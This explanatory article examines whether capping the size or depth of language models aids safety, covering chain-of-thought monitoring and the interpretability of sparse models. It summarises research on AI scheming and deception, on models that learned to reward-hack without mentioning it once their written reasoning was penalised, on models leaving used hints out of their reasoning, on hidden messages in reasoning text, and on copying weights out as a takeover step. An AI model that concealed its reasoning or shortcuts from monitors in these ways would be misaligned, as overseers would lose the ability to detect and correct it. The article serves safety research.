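# Limiting the Size and Depth of Language Models: What Is Lost, and How Models Cope with Hard Tasks

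## What a language model computes for each token, and what can be limited

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Chatbots, coding assistants and most AI agents run on one. The model's design limits how much arithmetic it does for each piece of text it produces. This limit depends on how many numbers the model holds and how many stages of calculation it runs one after another. Some researchers would keep parts of the design small, mainly because people find it hard to follow calculations that stay inside the network. For this reason, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, suggest that developers may want to avoid designs that can reason at length without writing anything down. Keeping a design small in this way has drawbacks, which depend on which quantity is limited.

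### One token at a time

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. IBM's Granite 4.1 has 100,352 and Google's Gemma 4 12B has 262,144, according to Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, an online catalogue of model designs. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The length of this list, often several thousand, is called the model's width.

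Nearly all current models process these vectors with a transformer, a network design from 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers. DeepSeek V3, a model from December 2024, has 61, as Raschka notes. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier in the text. It compares a token's vector with the vectors of the tokens before it, gives each of those a weight, and adds a weighted mix of their contents to the token's vector. The second, the feed-forward part, transforms each vector on its own. The next layer then repeats both steps on the result, using its own learned numbers.

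After the last layer, the model converts the vector for the last token in the text into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and in each one the model predicts the next token. A sampling step then picks a token according to the probabilities and appends it to the text, and the new token enters the first layer in the next forward pass. Researchers call this loop autoregressive generation, and a 300-token answer takes 300 forward passes.

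Ge and Liao (2026), in *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, point out that a standard transformer puts "what's 2+2" and a 30-by-30 maze through the same number of layers. A bounded-compute token predictor is a model that can do only a fixed maximum amount of computation for each token. Every standard transformer with a maximum text length is one.

### Three budgets

People often use the word "size" for several different quantities. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), an analysis of the resources reasoning models need to run, distinguishes memory, depth and work.

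Memory here means the parameter count, the number of values that training sets. The parameters hold everything the model has retained from its training text, such as French verbs or the boiling point of ethanol.

Depth is the number of operations that must run one after another in a forward pass, which for most purposes means the number of layers. A serial step is an operation that cannot start until an earlier one has finished. Finding which of a thousand names begin with Q takes many operations but little depth, because all the checks can run in parallel. Finding the manager of the manager of Ann's manager takes only three lookups, but the second and third each need the result of the one before.

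Work is the total number of operations, regardless of their order. Each parameter in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token. The fuller formula in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) adds one term that grows with the length of the text and another that grows with the vocabulary. The length term comes from attention. According to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, these extra attention operations outnumber all the others in training only when the text is longer than eight times the model's width, or about 65,000 tokens for a width of 8,192.

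The same chapter's accounting shows that models with the same number of parameters can differ in depth. In a typical layer of width *D*, attention holds about 4*D*² parameters and the feed-forward part about 12*D*², so *L* layers hold about 16*LD*². A model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192 therefore has about 64 billion parameters and uses about 129 billion operations per token. A model with 15 layers and twice the width has the same parameter count and uses the same number of operations per token, but is a quarter as deep.

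*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares a 36-layer model with a wider 9-layer one, each with 1.01 billion parameters, and finds that the deeper model is consistently better. The older and much-cited *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) suggests that depth matters less, because a 6-layer model came within 3% of the prediction error of the 48-layer GPT-2 at about the same parameter count. But average prediction error on ordinary text is a weak test of depth, since most words in such text do not depend on a long chain of steps.

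Released models vary just as much. The layer counts below come from Raschka's catalogue, and most of the figures for parameters in use come from Raschka's table *Percent Active Parameters per Token*.

| Model (developer) | Parameters, billions | In use per token, billions | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antares 1B (Cisco) | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (Meta) | 29.6 | 29.6 | 52 |
| Granite 4.1 30B (IBM) | 30 | 30 | 64 |
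| Command A+ (Cohere) | 218 | 25 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 284 | 13 | 43 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 295 | 21 | 80 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2,800 | 104 | 93 |

Hy3-preview and DeepSeek V4-Flash have parameter counts within 4% of each other, but one has nearly twice as many layers as the other. Command A+ has more than 200 times as many parameters as Antares but fewer layers. Kimi K3 has over 90 times as many parameters as Granite 4.1 30B but less than 1.5 times as many layers. So depth has grown much more slowly than parameter count over the years.

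The column for parameters in use reflects a design called mixture-of-experts. A layer in this design has many feed-forward parts, called "experts", instead of one, and a small routing calculation selects a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 stores 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion for any one token. The rule of two operations per parameter applies to the 104 billion.

### How information travels

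The number of layers matters more because a standard transformer mostly cannot feed a late layer's result back into earlier layers. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) describes two channels between positions in the text. The first is attention, through which the vector at one position after layer 10 can affect layer 11 at that position or any later one. Information on this channel moves forward through the text and to higher layers, never to lower ones. The second channel is the written token. The last layer's output determines the probabilities, a token is sampled, and that token becomes input to the first layer.

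This second channel is very narrow. With a vocabulary of 100,000, one token carries at most about 17 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 100,000). A vector of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each occupies about 131,000 bits, although not all of them are useful.

To answer "In what year was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born?", a model has to find the architect, Jørn Utzon, before it can find the year. If the name emerges at layer 20 of 60, forty layers remain for the second lookup. If it emerges at layer 55, the layers that could have supplied the year may already have run. Later positions in the text do not help much, because only their layers from 56 upward have access to the late result. But if the model writes "Jørn Utzon", the name enters at the first layer, and all sixty layers are available for finding the year. Tirosh and colleagues cite an experiment on two-step questions by Biran and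 colleagues, in which feeding the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of the failed answers.

Tirosh and colleagues also tested the bottleneck directly. They trained small two-layer models to track the order of five objects through a series of shuffles. The standard transformer, answering in one pass, could track up to 6 shuffles and did no better than chance from 12 on. They also trained a version that passed its full output probabilities, rather than only a token, from each position to the bottom of the next. This version solved every length in its training range, up to 16 shuffles, with the same two layers, the same number of training steps and 7% more parameters. The task is artificial and the models are tiny, but the two versions differ in little besides the route that information can take.

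These paths determine how many serial steps a model can take. Every move along the attention channel goes up one layer, so in a 60-layer model no path from the prompt to the next token has more than about 60 layer steps. This limit is the same for a prompt of ten tokens as for one of 100,000, because the extra tokens are processed in parallel and add no layers. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* also counts the depth of one forward pass for the whole prompt, and the same depth again for each generated token.

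A layer consists of many elementary additions and multiplications, and summing over a longer text takes slightly more of them in sequence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this increase is only logarithmic in the text's length. In their upper bound for Google's Gemma 3 27B, doubling the text adds 20 elementary steps to a total of more than 11,000.

Writing tokens increases serial depth far more. If a 60-layer model writes 1,000 tokens, a path can run through all 60 layers once per token, which gives up to 60,000 layer steps in sequence. A path reaches that ceiling only if every token carries a result that the next pass needs. A stock phrase, or a row of dots that would have been the same whatever the model had computed, carries no such result. The forum post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* started a debate on this point, in which even a critic of the title's claim said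 that adding such tokens increases serial depth at most logarithmically. Written reasoning presumably falls somewhere in between, since much of any sentence is grammar.

### Answering with and without written steps

A model's chain of thought, or CoT, is the reasoning it writes out as text before its answer and then reads back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes it as working memory that holds intermediate results for later steps to use. At first, users got models to produce a CoT by asking for one. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write a long CoT before they answer or act.

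No-CoT performance is how well a model does when it must answer immediately. Current models tend to reason unless something stops them, so *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a set of tests on an OpenAI model from September 2026, used the instruction "Emit the final answer as the very first token of your reply and stop", and confirmed that the model had generated no hidden reasoning tokens. On the 31 test sets with one-token answers, the model had to do all its computation in a single forward pass. Another six required longer answers, which let a model do some of the work as it writes, so the two sets of results are not quite comparable.

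The chain of thought matters for oversight as well as for ability. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning and actions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly as whether a monitor can use the chain of thought to determine if a model is taking dangerous actions. The paper distinguishes this from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. A chain of thought that leaves out half the steps is not fully faithful, but it may still reveal a theft to a monitor.

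Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model that writes out its reasoning because it can't do the task otherwise and one that merely tends to. Only the inability has to do with the model's depth, and training can remove the tendency.

### What a cap could apply to

A cap on parameters limits what a model can store but does not determine its depth. The 60-layer and 15-layer models above would either both pass or both fail. Whoever writes the rule would also have to decide whether to count all parameters or only those used for a given token. For Kimi K3, the two counts differ by a factor of 27.

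A cap on depth limits how many steps a model can take in sequence before it writes something. It doesn't limit the parameter count, because a developer can widen the layers. The cap would have to count every layer a token passes through, including repeats, because some models run the same layers more than once. Raschka lists GLM-5.4, from November 2026, as passing each token through 106 layers, of which only 78 are distinct. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* notes, as a practical advantage, that anyone who knows the architecture, the training recipe and the intended use can calculate such a measure before training begins.

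A cap on training compute limits the number of parameters only loosely and depth hardly at all. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass that adjusts the parameters, so the total is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Training the 64-billion-parameter example on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. A model a tenth the size would reach the same total on 100 trillion tokens. The formula does not include the number of layers or the number of tokens the model may write once it is in use.

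For each of the three, the question is how much limiting it reduces a model's usefulness and what can make up for the loss. The answers may differ. A document in the prompt can supply a fact that a small model never stored, but a prompt can't add layers. A shallow model therefore has to get the missing steps from the tokens it writes or from something outside the model.

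## The argument that a smaller or shallower model is safer

A shallow model has to write down the steps that do not fit in a forward pass, and people can read what it writes. The main safety argument for limiting depth starts from this fact. It has five premises:

1. A plan that could do serious harm takes many serial steps to work out.
2. One forward pass of a limited model does not have room for them.
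3. The model therefore has to put some of the steps into text.
4. The text means what it appears to mean.
5. Such models perform well enough that developers go on building them.

All five have to be true. If a model can plan harm silently, reading its text gives little protection. If deeper models are much more useful, developers will build those instead.

Fabien Roger (2023) gives the fullest statement of the argument in *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, a forum post about the first AGIs, which Roger defines as the first systems able to automate all cognitive tasks. Roger proposes that these systems will have language models at their core, that no single forward pass will be enough to find an effective plan to defeat humanity, and that the models will solve complex tasks by writing English. Roger gives the whole set a probability of about 20% if AGI arrives before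 2030. This makes such a future one worth preparing for, though Roger adds that these systems would still not be safe by default.

By 2025 the idea had much wider backing. Korbak and 40 coauthors, including Roger, came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They hold that current models have an "externalized reasoning property", meaning that on hard enough tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand what it writes there. They make no forecast about AGI and recommend reading the chain of thought only as an addition to other safety methods.

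### How many steps a dangerous plan takes

Roger's estimate relies on a comparison with people. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, and a person needs minutes to come up with a complex deceptive plan, so the plan takes more than 100,000 neural steps in sequence. The comparison is loose because one layer of a large model combines thousands of numbers at once and may do more work than a single round of neural firing. Roger concedes that a trained network might need only a few thousand steps to do what takes a brain far more.

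A model might also cause harm without planning because training has already given it a harmful habit. Roger thinks a takeover is unlikely to happen this way, because it would require unusual and specific actions, such as breaking into millions of devices at once, and a model earns no reward in training for carrying out the first 1% of such a plan. But a model that is extremely good at hacking might not need a plan. Roger gives the example of a model that acts out the kind of AI takeover story that GPT-2 could already write.

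The argument is weaker for smaller harms. A coding agent that leaves a familiar security hole in a program, or a purchasing agent that approves a fraudulent invoice, needs hardly any foresight. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe risks require extended reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model copying its own parameters to an outside computer. They call it an open question whether the worst harms in general require such reasoning, and they expect more exceptions as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes work. A model that already controls a power grid, for example, can do damage in one step.

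### How much fits in a forward pass

Roger expects models built before 2030 to have fewer than 2,000 layers. Roger reached this figure by assuming that developers will keep making models deeper as they make them larger. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, has 80 layers. On the trend Roger uses, a 2,000-layer model would have about 3,000 trillion parameters, more than 1,000 times as many as Kimi K3. Trends from other groups of models give 1,270 or 1,820 layers for a model of that size. Roger calls the extrapolation highly speculative.

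Models with published designs have so far stayed well below the ceiling. The deepest model in the table above has 93 layers, and GLM-5.4 passes each token through 106. But expense alone does not guarantee that models will stay below it. A model with 2,000 layers and a width of only 2,048 would have about 134 billion parameters by the formula 16*LD², which is fewer than several models in the table have. It would be slow to run, because the layers have to run one after another, and probably difficult to train. Still, anyone who wanted to rely on the ceiling would have to limit the number of layers directly.

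It is also unclear whether deception needs anything close to 2,000 steps. Roger's example of reasoning that should be too long for one pass takes four or five inferences. The model infers that it is probably in training, that good behaviour now will protect its goals from change, what good behaviour consists of here, and so which token to produce. Whether these inferences fit in 60 or 100 layers depends on how many layers each one takes, and whether the model has to make all of them afresh for every token. The 2,000-step estimate better fits finding a new way to defeat humanity, which is a far longer task than deciding to behave well for now.

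The premise can at least be tested. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) discusses what a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, would need if it relied on reading the chain of thought. Developers would have to measure which dangerous abilities a model has without its chain of thought, and establish that single forward passes cannot cause a catastrophe. A layer count does not establish this. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that reasoning without a chain of thought improves as models get better at predicting ordinary text, and also with some changes of architecture. So a better-trained model might do more in one pass than another model with the same number of layers.

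### Whether scarce computation discourages deception

An older argument does not depend on anyone reading the model's reasoning. Besides doing its task, a deceptive model has to work out when to behave well, which takes computation that an honest model does not need. If training favoured the least computation that gives correct answers, it should favour honesty.

Paul Christiano's *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018) states this as a conjecture about Boolean circuits, networks of simple logic gates whose size is the number of gates. Christiano uses "daemon" to mean a program with its own goals that predicts well only because good predictors survive selection. He suspects that the smallest circuit for a problem is never a daemon. He reasons that a daemon must contain gates that work out the answer to "Should I predict well?" Replacing those gates with a fixed "yes" would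 give a smaller circuit that still solves the problem and can no longer decide to stop predicting well.

Christiano had no proof and gave two reasons why one would be hard to find. Nobody has an exact definition of a daemon, and a daemon's parts may be so entangled, or even encrypted, that no efficient procedure could locate the gates to remove. He also did not think the question mattered much in practice, because nearly all realistic training favours simple programs over fast ones.

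In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Evan Hubinger argued that the conjecture fails when the smallest circuit has to learn. Suppose one enormous task is made up of many smaller ones, each of the form "classify this image according to these examples". A circuit that stored every answer would be huge, so the smallest circuit would probably contain a learning procedure that finds a program for each case and then runs it. The learning procedure is as small as it can be, but the programs it finds need not be small. If one of those programs is deceptive, the circuit behaves deceptively on that case.

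Readers of Hubinger's post disputed the step about learning. One objected that people search for a solution only when they don't know it, so the fastest circuit would contain good rules for each case and skip the search. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, where step-by-step search seems hard to beat. Another reader noticed that the proof uses no property of deception, so it would work equally well for any other trait that the learning procedure sometimes produced. The proof therefore shifts the question to whether fast learning procedures produce deceptive programs, which it does not answer.

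Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) also considers the extra reasoning that a neural network would need in order to scheme. A schemer, in Carlsmith's sense, performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, so it has to work out, for instance, that playing along serves its goals. Among arguments based on the finished model, Carlsmith knows of none more important against expecting schemers than this need for extra reasoning. After weighing this and other considerations, Carlsmith still puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model that is goal-directed, aware of its situation, somewhat better than human and trained by standard methods on long and varied real-world tasks.

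This argument gives little support for a cap on model size. The number of gates in a circuit corresponds to its total work and is a poor guide to its depth. More importantly, a cap doesn't penalize a model for using the layers it has. A 60-layer model runs all 60 for every token, and training gives it no credit for leaving any idle. Scheming would reduce accuracy on a token that takes every layer to get right, but on an easy token, like the last word of a common phrase, the model could use the spare layers for something else without losing accuracy. A tight limit might prevent extra reasoning on hard tasks, but most text contains plenty of easy tokens that leave room for it.

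### What has to appear in the text

If a plan needs more steps than one pass allows, a standard transformer has to write part of it out as tokens, because that is the only way to feed intermediate results back to its earlier layers. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* cites earlier experiments that support this, in which models had to reveal their reasoning when tasks were difficult enough.

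The plan could leave only a short trace. In a 60-layer model, 2,000 steps take at least 34 passes, each building on the one before. If one written token in ten carries a useful result, as Roger supposes for illustration, the plan would leave about 340 tokens, roughly a long paragraph. A plan of 100,000 steps, the figure from the comparison with people, would leave about 17,000. These are minimums, since a model is unlikely to devote every layer of every pass to a single line of thought. They also suggest that the argument is much stronger for elaborate schemes than for ones that only just exceed the limit.

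The reasoning a model writes out may not include the incriminating part. Suppose an agent needs to understand a company's network in order to repair it, and writes two pages of careful technical reasoning. An agent that meant to steal from the company could use the same two pages. The difference between them is a brief decision about what to do with the result, which may fit in a forward pass. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even on hard tasks, the chain of thought might contain only benign-looking reasoning.

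Some proposals for supervising written reasoning require the text to be complete and to cause the answer. Roger thinks both conditions are overrated, because a monitor needs only a model that cannot do an extremely hard task without writing out some of the relevant steps. Unfaithful explanations elsewhere would cause false alarms but would not hide a plan to defeat humanity. This weaker requirement is sensible, but it protects only against plans whose steps look suspicious on their own.

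*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three ways in which reading a chain of thought can fail. The text may leave out information needed to predict what the model will do, it may contain that information in a form nobody can follow, or the monitor may misjudge a clear text. Limiting depth affects only the first kind of failure, and only on tasks that need more depth than the limit allows.

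### Whether the text can be trusted

The argument for taking the text at face value is that a model learns most of its ability to reason from human writing, and can most easily use that ability in the same language. Roger argues that to use a private code spanning the whole vocabulary, the model would have to relearn reading, writing and reasoning. This would probably be too hard to achieve through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding good results. Korbak and colleagues similarly point to a strong "natural language prior" from the first stage of training.

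Experience with the reasoning models of 2025 mostly supported them. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), the weaker model GPT-4o read o3-mini's reasoning on programming tasks and flagged reward hacking, or getting a high score by a trick instead of doing the task. This could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. Korbak and colleagues cite cases in which models wrote "Let's hack" or explained that they were transferring money because a website had told them to. They add that nobody knows how much of this openness the tasks required and how much was habit.

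A model that writes out its reasoning only by habit can leave parts out, even when nobody is trying to remove the habit. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that models often used hints about the answer that researchers had put in the questions, but didn't mention them in their written reasoning. Using a hint takes almost no computation, so the models didn't need to write it down.

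Training can also widen the gaps. *CoT Monitoring* reports that when OpenAI researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, mild training produced better-behaved agents, but stronger training produced agents that cheated without writing about it. Korbak and colleagues warn of subtler pressures, such as rewarding shorter reasoning or training final answers to look good. Training the answers could change the reasoning too, because the same parameters produce both.

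Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a clear case from a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features typical of hacked solutions became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the reasoning was probably the cause.

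This was one small run, and at the end the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. Mentions fell even though the model's depth had not changed. Presumably the model never needed to write about a shortcut to take it, and the penalty weakened its habit of doing so. A shallower model might have needed to write down more of its reasoning, but only for shortcuts that were hard to find.

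Models can also adjust their reasoning on request, an ability that researchers call CoT controllability. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's run and adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this ability than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not yet exist. OpenAI finds that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability. Its researchers treat controllability and no-CoT ability as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, and conclude from both that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

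A model could, in principle, write text that looks innocent but has a second meaning only a model would detect. Roger expects some hidden content by default, since it would let a model do more reasoning in fewer words, and considers preventing it one of the most pressing neglected research problems. Limiting depth doesn't help with this problem and might make it worse, because a model that needs the text for its computation has more to gain from packing information into it.

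*Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training models directly for monitorability improved it across several settings, including in models whose monitorability had already declined. The researchers do not yet know whether the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion.

Even when the text is clear, the monitor reading it must be very reliable. Roger calculates the risk for a system that produces one deceptive plan an hour for ten years, or about 88,000 plans. A monitor that misses one in a million would have roughly an 8% chance of letting at least one through. If developers use each plan they catch to retrain the system, and the time to the next plan grows by 1% each time, the chance falls to about 0.06%. In this example, catching plans early and acting on them reduces the risk more than a modest improvement in the monitor would.

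### Whether such models can compete

Roger had two main reasons to think that models that reason in text would keep their lead. First, a transformer learns efficiently because computers can process every position in a text at once, and a network that fed its late results back through an internal channel would lose much of that advantage. Second, choosing a token is useful because it selects one line of reasoning, discards noise, and keeps the model's input close to the text it learned from. An internal channel would have to develop from nothing, with rewards that arrive only after thousands of steps. Readable reasoning also has commercial value, since customers use it to find out why a prompt went wrong.

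A reader of Roger's post was even more confident, expecting at least 90% of useful professional AI to consist of small components that pass each other readable records, because engineers could not make anything else reliable enough to sell. Roger gave a 5% chance that the first AGIs would follow the strict version of that design. One commenter doubted that the intermediate text would stay readable without major trade-offs, because training for performance makes it harder for people to interpret, even when it still looks like text.

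Roger's reasons for doubt include architectures with more internal steps, which are no longer hypothetical. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, in which the same layers run several times before the model writes a token. Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to weigh monitorability before adopting such a design, but their recommendation is not binding. Competitiveness now looks like the least secure of the five premises, because it depends on every leading developer forgoing any benefits of a deeper forward pass.

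### Proposals to cap parameters

With a legal limit, small or shallow models would not have to compete with larger or deeper ones. Existing proposals are rough, and they limit parameters instead of depth. *Cap Model Size for AI Safety*, a forum post of a few sentences, suggests lobbying for a maximum of perhaps "a couple hundred billion parameters". It argues that intelligence has diminishing returns, so a model as clever as a very clever person could do almost everything people need, except perhaps scientific research. Under the proposal, common deep-learning software would enforce the limit by not running larger models.

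A limit of 200 billion parameters would exclude four of the seven models in the table above if it counted all parameters, and none if it counted only those used for each token. It would also permit the narrow model with 2,000 layers and 134 billion parameters, so anyone persuaded by the argument about serial steps would want a different rule.

The replies raise three practical difficulties:

- **Efficiency.** Nobody knows how capable a model of a given size can become. The first models at any level of ability are unlikely to be within a factor of ten of the most efficient possible, so a fixed cap would permit more and more capable systems as methods improved. Developers would also have a reason to look for designs in which the parameter count means little.
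- **Evasion.** Each layer needs only the output of the layer before it. A program can therefore load a few layers, run them, save the result and load the next few, so that no running piece ever exceeds the limit. Much of the software is open source, and users could simply delete the check. One reply suggests restricting the size of graphics processors instead, which would be easier to enforce, though the original poster worries about the effect on people training simple models.
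- **Accuracy forgone.** Going from 99% to 99.9% correct removes nine errors in ten. In medicine, driving or industrial control, companies could plausibly say that the cap was killing people, and a regulator would have to resist that pressure year after year.

Another proposal sketched on a forum comes closer to the argument from readable text. It would ban models larger than the biggest that now exist and build advanced abilities from human-level specialists that talk to one another in plain language. People could read the messages and intervene. A computing specialist might learn to hide information in its messages, but a biology specialist trained differently would not know how to read it. The proposal would lower the cap as models became more efficient and raise it if researchers got better at understanding models' internals.

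People who replied to this version asked what would legally count as a language model and how anyone would punish violations. They also warned that models may not use plain language the way people do, and that a smaller network might be harder to interpret because it has to pack more into each neuron. The scheme also exposes only the messages between specialists. Each specialist could still be as deep as its developer liked, and a plan it could complete alone would not appear in those messages.

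## Are smaller and shallower models easier to understand?

People can read a chain of thought because it is text. Some also hope that a small model would let them understand the network itself, as the field of mechanistic interpretability aims to do. A model could be easier to understand in three ways. It could have fewer parts to inspect. Each part could stand for one thing, like a neuron that is active only on words for loud noises. Or people could be able to explain the model well enough to predict what it will do with new input.

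A smaller model has fewer parts, which helps a little. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the usual way of finding which parts matter, by interfering with them and watching the output, takes more computation as models grow. But even a model with a billion parameters would take a person about 32 years to look through at one parameter per second. The other two kinds of understanding do not follow from small size, and making a network smaller can make its parts harder to read.

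### Five features in two numbers

A feature is a property of the text that a model represents, such as the past tense or the name of a character. Models store more features than they have neurons by making the features overlap, which is called superposition. The simplest arrangement would be to give each feature its own neuron.

A network with only two numbers in which to store five features, A to E, can represent each feature as an arrow of length 1. The five arrows start at the same point and are spaced 72 degrees apart, so their tips form a pentagon. To record a feature, the network stores the two coordinates of its arrow's tip. To check for a feature, it measures how far the stored point lies along that feature's arrow. If only A is present, the reading is 1 for A, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Ignoring every reading below 0.4 leaves only A.

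The scheme fails when certain features occur together. If A and C are both present, their arrows add up to an arrow that points along B, which lies between them. B then reads 0.62 even though it is absent, while A and C read only 0.19 each. Superposition therefore works best for features that are rarely present at the same time, and most features of language are rare. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks learn such arrangements during training, including pentagons, and fit in more extra features as the features become rarer. It also warns that the neat shapes may be partly specific to toy models.

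All five features change the first of the two numbers, so nobody can tell from that number alone which feature is present. With five numbers, each feature could have its own. If a smaller network still has to represent the same features, each neuron has to represent more of them.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured how well neurons can be described in five-layer models trained on children's stories. A language model wrote a description of what each sampled neuron responds to, then used it to guess which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. Random guessing would score 50%. In ordinary models, the descriptions scored 56.5% with 256 neurons per layer, 60.5% with 1,024 and 66.7% with 8,192. Each figure is uncertain by about five points, so only the gap between the narrowest and widest models is reasonably clear.

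When the researchers allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer to be active at once, the score rose much more, to 86.6%. This model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to predict text about as well as the ordinary model with 1,024. The researchers then trained an ordinary layer to imitate one of these sparse layers, and found about 150 of the sparse neurons mixed together in each ordinary neuron.

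### What researchers learned from toy models

Researchers have explained some very small transformers almost completely. In 2021 researchers at Anthropic analysed two-layer models that contained only attention, and found a mechanism called an induction head. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer model adds numbers on a clock-like scale, where the total wraps round to zero. The model converts the numbers into angles and combines them with trigonometry.

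An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If "Mrs Dursley" appears early on and the latest word is "Mrs", the model should predict "Dursley". Each layer contains several attention calculations, called heads. A head in an early layer adds to each token a record of the token before it. A head in a later layer finds the token whose record matches the latest word, in this case "Dursley", and copies it. Since the second head uses the first one's output, the mechanism takes two layers.

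Some of this knowledge has carried over to useful models, but the complete explanations have not. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) recounts that later researchers found induction heads across many transformers, and that others traced how GPT-2 small identifies who received a gift in a sentence with two names. But when a team tried the same methods on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, they found the relevant components and only partly understood what these did. The two-layer models also left out the feed-forward parts, which hold most of the parameters in a typical layer and where superposition is a particular problem.

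### Models with most of their connections removed

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, gives the most direct measurement of what a model loses when it is made easier to understand. The researchers trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. A weight connects one part of the network to another, so setting it to zero removes that connection. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually lowered the number of nonzero weights allowed over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many others, which discourages superposition.

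The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of parts, that can do the task without the rest of the model. They switched parts off by freezing each at its average value, and used a training procedure to choose which to keep while holding the error on the task to a fixed target. Their main measure of interpretability is the number of connections left in the circuit, averaged over the tasks.

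Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit from the network, performance on the task collapsed.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

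A circuit for nested lists gives better evidence of understanding, because the researchers used it to predict the model's mistakes. To choose between closing a list with one bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and uses two if the average is high enough. If this explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it use too many. Both predictions held in the whole model, not only in the extracted circuit. The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

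Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. If that ratio held at larger scale, matching a dense model that cost $1 million to train would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. Better software could reduce this overhead, but part of it comes from hardware. AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built for such blocks do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for all the other units combined. The researchers do not expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones.

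If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes a model less capable but its circuits smaller. When the researchers made the network wider and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, however, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. This spread the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron had fewer. A tight cap on total size would rule out this improvement.

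Gao and colleagues have so far had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and the smallest model in the table of released models above has a billion parameters. Harder tasks also produced messier circuits. The six main channels of the nested-list circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

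### Whether a small circuit is a true one

A small circuit can look convincing and still misdescribe the model. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then ran the search procedure on a pointless task, answering "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. It found a circuit with about 30 parts that was over 95% accurate. A sensible task, choosing "he" or "she" to match the name, took about 10 parts. The procedure can evidently assemble a mechanism that the model never used.

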